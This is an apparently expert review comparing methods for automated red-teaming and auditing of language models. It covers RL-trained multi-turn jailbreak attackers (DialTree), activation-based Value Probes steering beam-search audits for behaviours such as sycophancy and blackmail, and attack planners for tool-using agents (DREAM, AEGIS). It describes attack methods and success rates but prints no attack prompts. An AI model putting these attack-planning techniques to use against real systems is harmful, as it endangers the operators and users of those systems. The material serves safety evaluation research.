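DialTree has no high-level policy. One language model, Llama-3.1-8B, writes some private reasoning and then the message. Guo and colleagues train it to maximise

probability of success within five turns − β × drift from the starting model

where β is only 0.001. The reward for a conversation is 1 if the judge, a small classifier called HarmAug-Guard, gives any exchange a harm score above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. There is no discount.

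An untrained Llama model often refuses to write attacks, and it has nothing to learn from if every conversation fails. Guo and colleagues therefore begin with supervised training on 397 conversations, generated by having another model play both sides. This also teaches the attacker to separate its reasoning from its message.

In the second stage, the attacker practises against Llama-3.2-1B. For each goal, it writes four candidate openings, gets a reply to each, writes four continuations of each resulting conversation, and so on for up to five turns. The program discards candidates that have the wrong format or contradict the goal. If more than 32 branches remain after a turn, the program keeps 32 at random. Unlike TAP, it doesn't prune by the judge's score, so a gradual opening can survive even if it has achieved nothing yet.

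The tree also saves queries. Thirty-two separate conversations of five turns need 160 replies from the target. A tree with two branches at every turn produces 32 conversations from 62 replies, because the conversations share their earlier turns.

### Group-relative returns in place of learned values

DialTree doesn't learn a value function. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the conversations that started from the same goal. Each conversation gets an advantage:

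advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes every token the attacker wrote in a conversation more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The opening therefore gets the same credit from a single conversation as the message that succeeded. The tree assigns credit more precisely because many conversations share an opening, and the opening's overall credit depends on how all of them end.

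For example, a group of eight conversations starts from two openings, A and B. Opening A has two continuations, A1 and A2, each leading to two conversations. Three of the eight succeed, an average of 0.375. The table leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which doesn't affect the signs.

| Message | Successes / conversations | Credit relative to the group | Credit relative to the value just before it |
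|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 3 / 4 | +0.375 | +0.375 |
| Opening B | 0 / 4 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Continuation A1 | 2 / 2 | +0.625 | +0.25 |
| Continuation A2 | 1 / 2 | +0.125 | −0.25 |

Both methods give the same result for the openings. The success rate of the conversations below an opening is a Monte Carlo estimate of its value, so DialTree gets much of the benefit of a value function without training one. The methods differ in how they treat A2. The state after opening A has a value of 0.75, and A2 lowers that to 0.5, so an attacker with an accurate value function would learn to avoid A2. GRPO rewards A2 slightly, because even a poor continuation of a good opening beats the group's average. It still rewards A1 more, so the policy moves in the right direction on average, but the signal is noisier.

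A learned value function can also generalise to a state that the attacker has seen only once, whereas group averages need several conversations that pass through the same state. However, group averages avoid the errors that one-step backups can pass to earlier turns.

Because every token received the same credit, training on a failed conversation also made the attacker less likely to produce the markers that separate its reasoning from its message, and it began to break the format. Without a correction, nearly all conversations were malformed within 40 training steps and the reward fell almost to zero. Guo and colleagues solved this by excluding the markers from the update when the advantage was negative. Excluding them from every update only delayed the collapse.

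### Results on twelve targets and tests of the parts

Guo and colleagues tested DialTree on 200 HarmBench goals and twelve models it had not trained against. They allowed one conversation of up to five turns per goal, without tree search, and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o scored a reply 5, the top mark.

| Attacker | Six closed targets | Six open targets |
|---|---|---|
| DialTree | 82.7% | 80.2% |
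| DialTree after supervised training only | 29.6% | 44.3% |
| X-Teaming | 29.3% | 45.2% |

The supervised start alone matched X-Teaming, the best earlier method on average, so DialTree's whole lead comes from the second stage. That stage helped most where the supervised start barely worked, raising the ASR on Claude Sonnet 4 from 1.5% to 71%. DialTree's ASR averages 85.3% on ten of the twelve targets, but Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-20b lower the overall average to about 81%. X-Teaming benefits more from repeated attempts, and on four of the targets, allowing five attempts per goal reduced DialTree's lead from about 40 percentage points to 21.

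In a smaller set-up with 200 training goals and two branches per turn, Guo and colleagues removed parts of the method and averaged the results on three targets:

| Version | Average ASR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.2% |
| Without the topic check | 69.3% |
| Without the format check | 65.5% |
| Without either check | 51.2% |
| Separate conversations in place of a tree | 66.3% |

The checks mattered more than the tree. On a wider set of ten targets, the tree version did better on nine and equally well on one, but all ten comparisons used the same two trained attackers, and training runs vary. When Guo and colleagues repeated the full training five times, the standard deviation was 6 points on GPT-4o and 11 on Grok 4. An advantage of 9 or 10 points could therefore be partly due to chance, although the tree version also needed fewer queries.

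The ASR rose as Guo and colleagues lengthened the training conversations from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. They suspect that a single reward at the end becomes too sparse over longer conversations, a problem that Belaire and colleagues' turn-by-turn scores address. Adding more training goals did not reliably help either. In the smaller set-up, going from 200 goals to 500 lowered the ASR on GPT-4o from 77.5% to 51%. Guo and colleagues attribute this drop to less informative examples, but they did not test that explanation directly.

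### Cost, judges and transfer

Training the hierarchical attacker took 10 hours on two H100 processors and about 10,000 exchanges with the target. DialTree trained on eight A100 processors, and its settings allow 580,000 exchanges. The hierarchical attacker needs fewer exchanges partly because its value function can rank several candidate messages before it sends one. DialTree has to send each candidate and continue the conversation to evaluate it.

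Belaire and colleagues depend more heavily on their judge, Llama Guard, which scores each turn, supplies the token rewards, determines which tokens to examine and apparently decides the final test as well. An attacker can therefore do well by finding texts that Llama Guard misjudges. DialTree takes only a yes or no from its training judge, a small model trained to imitate Llama Guard 3. That judge flagged 27% of the harmless requests in one benchmark, but DialTree's results are more credible because a separate judge, GPT-4o, scores the final test. GPT-4o's marks agreed fairly well with human raters' marks on 132 exchanges (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement), although the raters were three of the researchers.

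DialTree also seems to transfer better. The hierarchical attacker's ASR fell from 97.0% on its training target to 55.0% on GPT-4o at best, while DialTree trained against a much weaker model and still reached 86% on GPT-4o. But the figures from the two papers are hard to compare, as their results for the same rivals show:

| Attacker and target | ASR in Belaire and colleagues, up to 30 turns | ASR in Guo and colleagues, up to 5 turns |
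|---|---|---|
| MTSA on Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 41% |
| X-Teaming on Llama-3.1-8B | 86.1% | 43% |
| MTSA on GPT-4o | 31.5% | 43.5% |
| X-Teaming on GPT-4o | 17.5% | 48% |

The longer limit and the different judge could explain the higher rates on Llama, but they should also have raised the rates on GPT-4o, which are lower. Something else in the set-ups must differ, perhaps how each team ran the competing methods. DialTree's better transfer is therefore plausible but uncertain, and these results don't show whether it comes from GRPO, the private reasoning or the supervised start.

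Newer models have superseded all the closed targets in both papers, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, as well as the open Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current models. The open targets are still useful for comparing training methods, because their weights don't change and other researchers can repeat the tests using the same judge and turn limit for each method.

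## Estimating a conversation's value from the audited model's activations

DialTree estimates the value of an opening from how the conversations that follow it end, so it has to run those conversations first. A program that could estimate the value of a half-finished conversation directly would avoid many of those queries. Jao and Lampinen get such an estimate from the target's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Their Value Probes are simple formulas that predict later judge scores from these numbers. They used the probes to guide audits for 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare, and compared the results with those of Petri, a widely used auditing tool.

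### How a Petri audit decides which branch to follow

Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools.

An audit starts from a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario to test. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of a user near the start of a manic episode who wants support for rash plans. The auditor, a language model, turns the seed into a system prompt and a first message. It can also give the target model imaginary tools and make up their results. The two models then take turns until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches a turn limit, and a judge scores the finished transcript from 1 to 10 on several dimensions.

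The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The auditor keeps a record of the abandoned branch, but the target does not. Petri therefore searches a tree of conversations one branch at a time. Each choice to continue or roll back depends on the auditor's implicit estimate of the current state's value.

Early auditors were bad at judging a conversation's value. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that they rarely used rollback. When the target refused, some repeated the request in similar words or applied more pressure, which typically led to more refusals. Others dropped a promising line after a single setback. Anthropic rewrote the auditor's instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks, and considers the balance better but still imperfect.

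### Beam search over conversations

Jao and Lampinen take this decision away from the auditor, which now only proposes messages. A beam search decides which conversations to continue. Bruce Lowerre used this method for speech recognition in 1976, and it keeps a fixed number of branches alive at every depth. Each turn of the audit has four steps:

1. The program starts with four live conversations.
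2. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, proposes two next messages for each one.
3. The target replies to all eight messages.
4. The program ranks the eight resulting conversations, keeps the best four and permanently drops the rest.

Over 12 turns this takes 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 replies from the target. Afterwards a judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores every node, meaning one message and its reply, from 0 to 1. The audit's result is the highest of these scores, called the peak score. The peak score is not an attack success rate, so an average peak of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of audits found the behaviour.

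The amount of computation a beam search needs is known in advance, and the program can run its branches in parallel. But the search never returns to a branch it has dropped, whereas UCT eventually would. All four branches kept after a turn can come from just two conversations, and those two can come from a single conversation one turn earlier. All the remaining branches may therefore soon share one opening, and the search cannot undo an early mistake in the ranking.

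The ranking therefore has to account for the scores a conversation could reach later. If it used only current scores, as TAP does, the search would permanently drop openings that score low at first but lead to high scores later.

### Mean and maximum backups

To train a probe, Jao and Lampinen need conversations with known values. They take finished audits in which every node has a judge score r(s), and work backwards from the end of each branch. They compare two backups, with γ at 0.9:

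mean backup: V(s) = r(s) + γ × (average V of the children)

maximum backup: V(s) = r(s) + γ × (highest V among the children)

A node's children are the continuations that the audit tried, and the value of the last node in a branch is its score. For example, a node with a score of 0.1 has two children, which end their branches and have scores of 0.2 and 0.8. The mean backup gives the parent a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the maximum backup gives it 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

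The mean backup estimates a conversation's value if the auditor keeps proposing messages as it does now, as in the ordinary Bellman equation. The maximum backup approximates the Bellman optimality equation but gives higher estimates. The optimality equation averages over the target's possible replies before choosing the best message. An audit has only one reply to each message, so the maximum also favors messages that happened to get a high-scoring reply. If two messages each score 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the best choice is worth 0.5, but at least one of them scores 1 in 75% of cases, so the maximum averages 0.75.

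Both backups also leave out whatever would have happened after a branch stopped. A conversation that scores 0.5 on every turn has a starting value of 3.59 if it runs for 12 turns, but 0.95 if the search drops it after two. So the training values partly reflect which branches an earlier search continued.

### The linear probe

As a language model processes a token, it carries a long list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to it. Jao and Lampinen take these lists from one layer for every token in a node, covering both the auditor's message and the target's reply, and average them into a single list h. The model has the whole conversation up to that point in its context, so h can also reflect earlier turns. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

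estimated value = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

Jao and Lampinen fit the probe by finding the weights that minimise the squared difference between its estimates and the values from the backup, which stay fixed. They fit a separate probe for each behaviour and model size, and choose the layer that predicts best on held-out examples.

Other researchers had already used linear probes on a model's activations to detect deception or determine whether a statement is true. Most of those probes classify the current state, whereas a Value Probe predicts what will happen later in the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), an earlier paper that Lampinen also worked on, found that a model can represent the same information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual at the end. Jao and Lampinen take such shifts as a sign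 that activations track where a conversation is going. But a probe uses the same weights on every turn, so weights that work early in a conversation may work less well later.

Probes can also learn shortcuts. Before settling on Value Probes, Jao and Lampinen trained simpler probes on pairs of conversations, one that showed a behaviour and one that did not, and made the pairs in four ways. A probe trained on pairs in which a separate model had written the contrasting reply ranked a positive example above a negative one 94% of the time on pairs made the same way, but only 51% of the time, about chance, on pairs made in the other ways. It had probably learned to recognise the separate model's style. Training on a balanced mixture of all four kinds raised the figure for transfer to 72%.

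A Value Probe might similarly detect the scenario, because the seed text affects every node in an audit. Jao and Lampinen list several checks for this, such as testing a probe on scenarios left out of its training data. Beam search also provides some protection, because all eight candidates come from the same scenario. Anything the probe detects from the scenario alone shifts all their values together and leaves the ranking unchanged.

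### Results on three sizes of Gemma 3

Jao and Lampinen tested three open models from Google and ran ten audits for each behaviour, model and method. The table gives the average peak score over the 18 behaviours, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 ± 0.11 | 0.57 ± 0.10 | 0.57 ± 0.10 |
| Beam search, random selection | 0.74 ± 0.08 | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.10 |
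| Beam search, mean-backup probe | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.81 ± 0.08 |
| Beam search, maximum-backup probe | 0.85 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.80 ± 0.07 |
| Beam search, ranking by a judge | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.76 ± 0.08 |

Jao and Lampinen gave Petri the same token budget as the beam search by reading each Petri audit only up to the point where it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. They counted the auditor's and the target's tokens separately, which gave two cut-off points, and used the later one. This choice favours Petri.

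The beam search with a probe scored 0.30 to 0.34 higher than Petri on the 4B model and 0.22 to 0.24 higher on the 12B and 27B models. Roughly 60% to 80% of this gain did not require a probe, since choosing the four survivors at random beat Petri by 0.24 ± 0.11 on the 4B model, 0.15 ± 0.10 on the 12B and 0.15 ± 0.11 on the 27B.

Jao and Lampinen credit this part to the search's breadth and its re-scoring of sibling branches at every turn. But random selection uses no scores during the search, so re-scoring can't explain its lead. Breadth may explain it, or the auditor may do better when it cannot abandon a conversation. The two programs could also differ in other ways, because Petri's auditor has to manage the whole scenario while the beam search asks its auditor only for messages. Running eight separate 12-turn conversations in the new program would use the same 96 replies and show how much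 branching adds. The peak is also a maximum over many noisy scores, so it favours whichever method gets more scored replies per token.

The evidence for the probes is cleaner because the probe and random-selection versions differ only in the ranking. The probes added between 0.06 and 0.10, and all six 95% intervals for the difference exclude zero in behaviour-by-behaviour comparisons. Nobody trained the auditor for this task, so the improvement comes entirely from better choices among its proposals.

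A higher peak score isn't always a more useful finding, however. Anthropic had trouble with early Petri auditors that pressured the target into behaviour that matters only when it arises naturally. Petri's judge now also rates how realistic a scenario is, but the values that guide the beam search include only the behaviour score, so they don't penalise unnatural ways of reaching a high score. Most tree searches on language models have the same weakness.

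### Matching a judge at lower cost

In the last version in the table, Claude Opus 4.8 ranks the candidates. It reads each conversation and forecasts how strongly the target will show the behaviour in the coming turns. The program takes the median of three forecasts, which adds 3 × 96 = 288 judge calls per audit. Every version also needs one call per node for the final scoring, so replacing the ranking judge with a probe reduces the total from 384 calls to 96. The probe takes almost no extra compute, because the target has already computed the activations while writing its reply.

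The probes did about as well as this judge. The judge's average lead was never more than 0.05, and it trailed both probes on the 27B model. In four of the six comparisons, the 95% interval includes zero. The judge led the mean-backup probe by 0.05 ± 0.04 on the 4B model and trailed it by the same amount on the 27B. The probes also ranked individual nodes well. Their C-index was above 0.8, meaning that in more than 80% of comparisons between a node the judge had flagged and one it had not, the probe gave the flagged node the higher value.

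The saving doesn't account for training the probe. If a tester trains a probe on 100 audits of 96 nodes each and has a judge score every node once, that takes 9,600 calls, as many as the ranking judge needs for about 33 audits. Training a new probe for only a handful of audits therefore takes more judge calls than it saves, unless the tester already has scored audits to train it on.

The judge performs similarly while reading only text, so it is also unclear whether the activations contain useful information that the transcript does not. A small language model trained to predict the same values from the text would be a useful comparison.

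### Why the two backups performed alike

The choice between the mean and the maximum made little difference. The maximum-backup probe was ahead by 0.04 ± 0.03 on the 4B model and by 0.01 ± 0.03 on the 12B, and behind by 0.01 ± 0.03 on the 27B.

Jao and Lampinen suggest three explanations. With only two proposals per conversation, the better child is usually close to the average of the two, so the two sets of training values are highly correlated. A linear formula may also be too simple to represent the gap between the best and the average continuation. Finally, each value includes the judge's errors on several later nodes, which may hide the difference.

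The noise is probably substantial. In Anthropic's preliminary experiments with Petri, two scores from the same judge for the same transcript typically correlated at only 0.75 to 0.85. But even with a perfect judge, the search would hide some of the difference. The search uses only the order of the candidates, so it doesn't matter that the maximum backup gives higher values overall. It also keeps four of the eight, so two rankings lead to the same choice whenever they agree on the top four. With ten proposals per conversation, the best would differ more from the average, and the search would have to be more selective. Jao and Lampinen also think more proposals would be needed to tell the explanations apart.

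### Training on a weaker model's audits

A probe has to learn from conversations in which the behaviour appears, and a well-aligned target produces few of them. Jao and Lampinen therefore trained probes for larger models on audits of Gemma 3 4B:

1. They keep the transcripts of the 4B audits and the judge's scores, and compute the values from those scores.
2. They run each transcript through the larger model, which writes nothing itself, and record its activations at every node.
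3. They fit a probe that predicts the values from the larger model's activations.

In reinforcement learning, this is called off-policy training, because the data come from a different model than the one the estimates are for. The values reflect how conversations go with the 4B model, so they may be far too high for a model that is more resistant. That doesn't matter as long as they rank conversations correctly. The method would fail if the larger model resisted in exactly the conversations where the smaller one gave in.

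| Ranking method | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum backup, own audits | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.80 ± 0.07 | not tested |
| Maximum backup, 4B audits | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 0.79 ± 0.10 |
| Mean backup, own audits | 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.81 ± 0.08 | not tested |
| Mean backup, 4B audits | 0.79 ± 0.08 | 0.81 ± 0.07 | 0.79 ± 0.08 |
| Random selection | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.11 |

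On the two larger Gemma 3 models, the borrowed audits worked as well as the target's own. The average differences were at most 0.011, with intervals no wider than ±0.034. On Gemma 4 31B, which is from the next generation of models, the borrowed probes beat random selection by 0.11 on average and did better on 15 of the 18 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the Gemma 4 column, so those figures are not comparable with the others.

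Jao and Lampinen conclude that a tester can use old audits to search a new model with no measurable loss in performance compared with a probe trained on the new model. They show this for Gemma 3, but they did not train a probe on Gemma 4's own audits. The targets were also not especially well aligned. Random selection reached an average peak of 0.68 on Gemma 4 31B, so the experiment provides little evidence about targets that almost never show the behaviour, which is the case that motivated the method.

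A probe that has learned only from the 4B model's replies has no information about a larger model's particular weaknesses, so the transfer suggests that it detects general signs that a conversation is heading towards the behaviour. Both models probably represent these signs because they process the same text.

### Adding up scores when only the peak counts

A probe estimates a discounted sum of scores, but the audit reports the highest single score. The two can disagree, as in these four-turn conversations:

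| Judge scores | Discounted sum | Peak score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.5 |
| 0, 0, 1.0, 0 | 0.81 | 1.0 |

A search guided by the sum of the scores ranks the conversation that stays mildly bad above the one that contains a complete failure. The maximum backup doesn't fix this, because it takes the maximum over branches but still adds up the scores within each one.

Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, changed the backup itself. They were interested in drug design, where a program needs to find one excellent molecule and the quality of the others hardly matters. Their rule replaces the sum with a maximum:

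V(s) = the larger of r(s) and γ × V(next state)

This gives the steady conversation a value of 0.5 and the other 0.81, which ranks them correctly. In a toy problem with gold mines on a grid, the route with the highest total (27.5) had no mine worth more than 6, while another route had a total of 26.8 and a mine worth 9. In all ten runs, ordinary Q-learning settled on the route with the higher total, and the new rule found the best mine.

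The discount can still distort the ranking of conversations. With γ at 0.9, a score of 1.0 on the twelfth turn is worth only 0.31 on the first, so it ranks below an immediate score of 0.35. An audit with a fixed number of turns can avoid this by setting γ to 1.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows that the simple rule can choose the wrong action when replies are random, because it averages later outcomes before taking the maximum, rather than taking the maximum for each outcome and then averaging. Suppose a conversation has just scored 0.6 and has one turn left, with γ at 1. A bold message would score 1.0 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a cautious one would always score 0.7. The bold message gives an average peak of 0.8, because the 0.6 still counts if it fails. The simple rule averages the bold message's outcomes to 0.5, takes the larger of that and 0.6, and so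 values the message at 0.6. It therefore chooses the cautious message, which it values at 0.7.

Veviurko and colleagues solve this by adding the best score so far to the state. In a beam search, that score could come from any branch, because the audit reports one peak for the whole tree. Once any branch has scored 0.6, the others can improve the result only by exceeding 0.6. The best set of four conversations may therefore include risky ones. Four conversations that each have an independent 25% chance of scoring 1.0 give an average peak of at least 0.68, compared with 0.5 for four that are certain to peak at 0.5.

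The mismatch probably did limited damage in Jao and Lampinen's experiments. Their judge rates the target's replies "so far", so its scores may well stay high after a clear failure. If a 12-turn conversation scores 0 on the first two turns and 1.0 on the rest, its sum is 5.28, well above the 3.59 for a steady 0.5. The ranking judge also provides some evidence that the damage was limited. It forecasts how strongly the behaviour will appear without adding up scores, and it did no better than the probes overall. The mismatch would matter more if the judge scored each reply separately and the failure lasted a single turn, such as one lie in an otherwise honest conversation.

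### Limits of the method

The published method needs the target's activations, so it works for open models and for developers testing their own models, but not for outsiders who can only send messages to a commercial model. If probes mostly detect general signs in the text, an outsider could perhaps run the commercial model's transcripts through an open model and estimate the value from that model's activations. Jao and Lampinen did not test this approach.

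The experiments used a single discount factor, one layer for each model and one way of averaging the activations. Nearly all the results come from Gemma 3. The transfer test used a single newer model from the same family, so it is unknown whether a probe would transfer between families. A wider range of search methods is also untested. Jao and Lampinen suggest using a probe in Monte Carlo tree search, where it could replace most rollouts. After the third turn of a 12-turn audit, a rollout needs up to nine more replies, while the probe needs at most one pass of the transcript through the target.

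The 18 behaviours come from the default list of Bloom, another open-source testing tool, and each needs its own probe. Training a probe for a new behaviour requires audits in which some model has already shown that behaviour to some degree, so the method cannot guide a search for a kind of failure that nobody has yet seen or described to a judge.

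## Planning attacks on agents that use tools

In most tests so far, the target only wrote text, and the transcript contained nearly everything that could affect its next reply. An agent is a language model that can also act by calling tools, such as an e-mail account, a database or a program that runs code.

Tool calls leave effects outside the conversation. If the shop assistant from the earlier example can write notes on a customer's account, a note it writes on Monday may change what it does on Friday. To return to an earlier point, a tester has to restore the account as well as resend the transcript.

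One step can also make another possible. A request about a particular order is useless until the attacker knows the order number, so a step that only produces that number can be essential even though the judge scores it 0. In the discount-code example, the patient opening only raised the chance of success, but an attack that uses tools may have no chance without its first step.

The attacker also usually cannot see the database behind the agent's replies or the list of actions the agent has permission to take.

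### Hidden states and belief states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the attacker cannot see the state. After each action, the attacker receives an observation, such as the agent's reply, whose probability depends on the hidden state. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) uses this model for attacks on automated network defenders, and *DREAM* (Lu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for attacks on agents.

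Different hidden states can produce the same reply, so the latest reply is not enough to choose the next action. The standard solution is a belief state, which gives each possible hidden state a probability based on everything the attacker has done and seen. After action a and observation o, the attacker updates the belief b:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o|s′,a) Σₛ P(s′|s,a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The first factor then gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely, and the sign ∝ means the attacker rescales the results to add up to 1. When the belief replaces the state, the Markov assumption holds again and the Bellman equations apply.

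For example, the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that the shop assistant has access to customer records. Request A succeeds with probability 0.40 if the assistant has access and never succeeds otherwise. Request B succeeds with probability 0.25 in either case. The attacker can make only one of these requests. Without more information, A has a 0.20 probability of success, so B is better. But the attacker could first ask a harmless question, which the assistant answers 90% of the time if it has access and 20% of the time if it does not.

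| Result of the question | Probability | Belief in access afterwards | Best request | Its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.55 | 0.82 | A | 0.33 |
| No answer | 0.45 | 0.11 | B | 0.25 |

The average value after the question is 0.29, which a discount factor of 0.9 reduces to 0.26. This is still slightly more than the 0.25 from making request B immediately, so the information is worth the delay even though asking the question earns no reward and doesn't change the system.

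Exact planning with beliefs quickly becomes impossible because a belief needs a probability for every hidden state, and twenty unknown yes-or-no facts about a system give about a million states. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS* that an earlier study of network attacks as a POMDP was limited to 7 machines. Practical systems therefore use something simpler than a full belief state.

### DREAM's knowledge graph

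DREAM, which Lu and colleagues published in December 2025, plans attacks that move between environments. It has a library of 1,986 prepared steps for 349 simulated environments, such as a medical database or a system for managing remote workers. Nearly all the steps have one of three roles. Scouts (551 steps) look for information, seeders (139) change something in the environment to prepare for a later step, and exploiters (1,283) try to cause harm. A language model simulates how the environments respond and change.

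DREAM's belief state is what Lu and colleagues call a knowledge graph. In practice it is a structured record of items the attacker has found, such as customer numbers. After a successful step, a language model reads the agent's reply, extracts any new items and adds them:

new record = old record ∪ new items

Before the next step, the program inserts the items that the prepared message needs. The items can come from any environment, so a customer number from one system can be used in an attack on another.

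This record has no probabilities. An item is either in it or not, so if the agent invents a customer number, that number counts as real and the update rule never removes it. The published algorithm also leaves the record unchanged after a failed step, whereas in the example above, silence lowered the belief in access from 0.5 to 0.11. DREAM loses this information, but its belief state takes little computation to maintain across hundreds of environments.

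### A value function without backups

At each turn, DREAM searches the library for steps related to its record, groups them by purpose and keeps 20 to 30 candidates from the most promising group. It then chooses the candidate with the highest value:

V = w₁ × score + w₂ × share of requirements met + w₃ × bonus

The score reflects the step's success rate and impact in earlier tests. The next term is the share of the step's required items that are already in the record, so a step with two of its four items gets 0.5. The bonus rewards landmarks, such as entering an environment for the first time. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance among these three terms. If a path keeps failing, the program returns to an earlier decision and tries another candidate.

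This value function is a hand-built heuristic with no backed-up outcomes, so the value of a scouting step does not change when that step makes a serious attack possible four steps later. The heuristic only works around the credit assignment problem, though Lu and colleagues present it as an answer. Its second term favours steps that use information but gives no credit to the steps that find it, so a scouting step has to be chosen for its own score or for a bonus.

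Shaikh and colleagues also give fixed rewards for information. Their attacker receives 0.2 for discovering a machine, 0.5 for scanning one and 5 for gaining access. They train it with PPO, so it can also learn from later rewards, but the bonus for a discovery is the same whether or not it helps the attack. In the belief example, by contrast, the question was worth asking only because the answer could change the attacker's next request.

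In one failed DREAM run, the first two steps succeeded and the next eight failed, because the attacker had found employee numbers but the systems it tried next required biometric data. The library lists what each step needs but apparently not what it yields, so the program could not check in advance whether any sequence of steps would produce the biometric data.

### Results on twelve agents

Lu and colleagues tested agents built on 12 models, with 100 attack chains for each. The attack success rate was 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Grok-4, 62% for GPT-5, and between 67% and 83% for the other nine.

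According to the paper's abstract, the chains succeed in over 70% of cases for most models. But the ASR is the success rate of individual steps, including steps on paths the program later abandoned, and a successful step may only be a scout's question. If each step had an independent 76% chance of success, five in a row would succeed only 25% of the time without retries. The 24% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown by type of harm, where its rate is above 27% in all eight categories. The two sets of figures are probably based on different ways of counting attempts, for instance because one step can belong to several categories.

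To study the effect of length, Lu and colleagues planned equal numbers of chains for each length from one to five steps. If a chain failed to reach its planned length, they kept its longest successful part. Average severity rose from about 1.5 for one step to more than 10 for five. They call this a domino effect and report that severity grew faster than an exponential baseline of 1.19 to the power of the number of steps.

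That baseline is easy to beat because it reaches only 2.4 at five steps. Severity is defined as a discounted sum of the rewards for each step, so five unrelated successes of equal size would have nearly five times the severity of one. The one-step group also includes failed first attempts, which lower its average, whereas the five-step group includes only chains that got that far. These two effects could account for much of the rise.

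The same selection may explain why five-step chains against Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest severity, at 14.4. Lu and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can do more damage once an attack succeeds. But at most about 20 chains per model had a planned length of five, and few of those can have succeeded against a model that stopped three-quarters of all steps. Severity also rose with the number of environments a chain visited, but this is partly an effect of length, since a chain needs at least five steps to visit five environments.

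The only ablation replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that plans the attacks, with other models. Severity rose with length for all of them, and more steeply for the more capable planners. Lu and colleagues did not remove the knowledge graph, the value function or the backtracking, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

They tested one defence, a set of safety instructions in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the attack success rate rose from 76% to 83%. They think the instructions lost influence as the conversation grew, but did not test that explanation. Three runs without the defence gave 75%, 76% and 77%, so the increase may be real, although three identical runs on another model ranged from 76% to 83%. The result is evidence that this prompt did not help, but it is little evidence about other defences, such as limits on what the agent's tools can do.

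### Passing value back over a known graph

A planner can calculate the value of an attack route before trying it if it has a description of what each step requires and produces. AEGIS, by Tung and colleagues at the Singapore Armed Forces' cyber test centre, does this for ordinary computer networks. It prepares scenarios for cyber-defence exercises, in which the organisers own the network and have full access to every machine.

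AEGIS first tests each possible attack step separately. For every step that works, it records the access the step requires, the access it gives, and a confidence p between 0 and 1. These records form a graph whose states are the sets of machines the attacker controls. The program then searches for a route through the graph with Monte Carlo tree search, running the steps on real machines. One step takes 10 to 20 minutes, far too long for the thousands of rollouts that Lee and colleagues used in their aircraft simulations, so AEGIS needs good estimates before the search begins. It computes them with a recursion:

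Q(s,a) = p × γ × V(next state)

V(s) = the highest Q(s,a) among the available steps

The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the recursion looks at most four steps ahead. Suppose the goal is worth 1, and the attacker can reach it by a route of three steps with a confidence of 0.9 each, or by a single step with a confidence of 0.5:

| | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Long route, one step from the goal | 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.81 |
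| Long route, two steps from the goal | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Long route, at the start | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Single step | 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.45 |

AEGIS therefore chooses the longer route, whose first step achieves nothing by itself. DREAM's heuristic cannot make this calculation. The discount still penalizes longer routes. A fourth step at the same confidence would lower the long route's value to 0.43, and AEGIS would choose the single step even though the four-step route succeeds 66% of the time. A five-step route is beyond the horizon and gets no value.

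### The missing failure term

The recursion covers only what happens if a step succeeds. The full Bellman equation has a second term for failure, which leaves the attacker where it was:

Q(s,a) = p × γ × V(next state) + (1 − p) × γ × V(s)

Tung and colleagues drop this term for two reasons. It makes the value of s depend on itself, so the program would have to repeat the calculation until the values settled. They also argue that a failed step gives the attacker no new options.

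Without the term, the recursion treats every failure as the end of the attempt, so it undervalues states where the attacker can try another step after one fails. Suppose the attacker can reach state X, where either of two steps could lead to the goal, each with a confidence of 0.5, or state Y, where only one step could, with a confidence of 0.6.

| | AEGIS's value | Value if the attacker can try the second step after a failure | Chance of reaching the goal |
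|---|---|---|---|
| State X | 0.45 | 0.65 | 75% |
| State Y | 0.54 | 0.54 | 60% |

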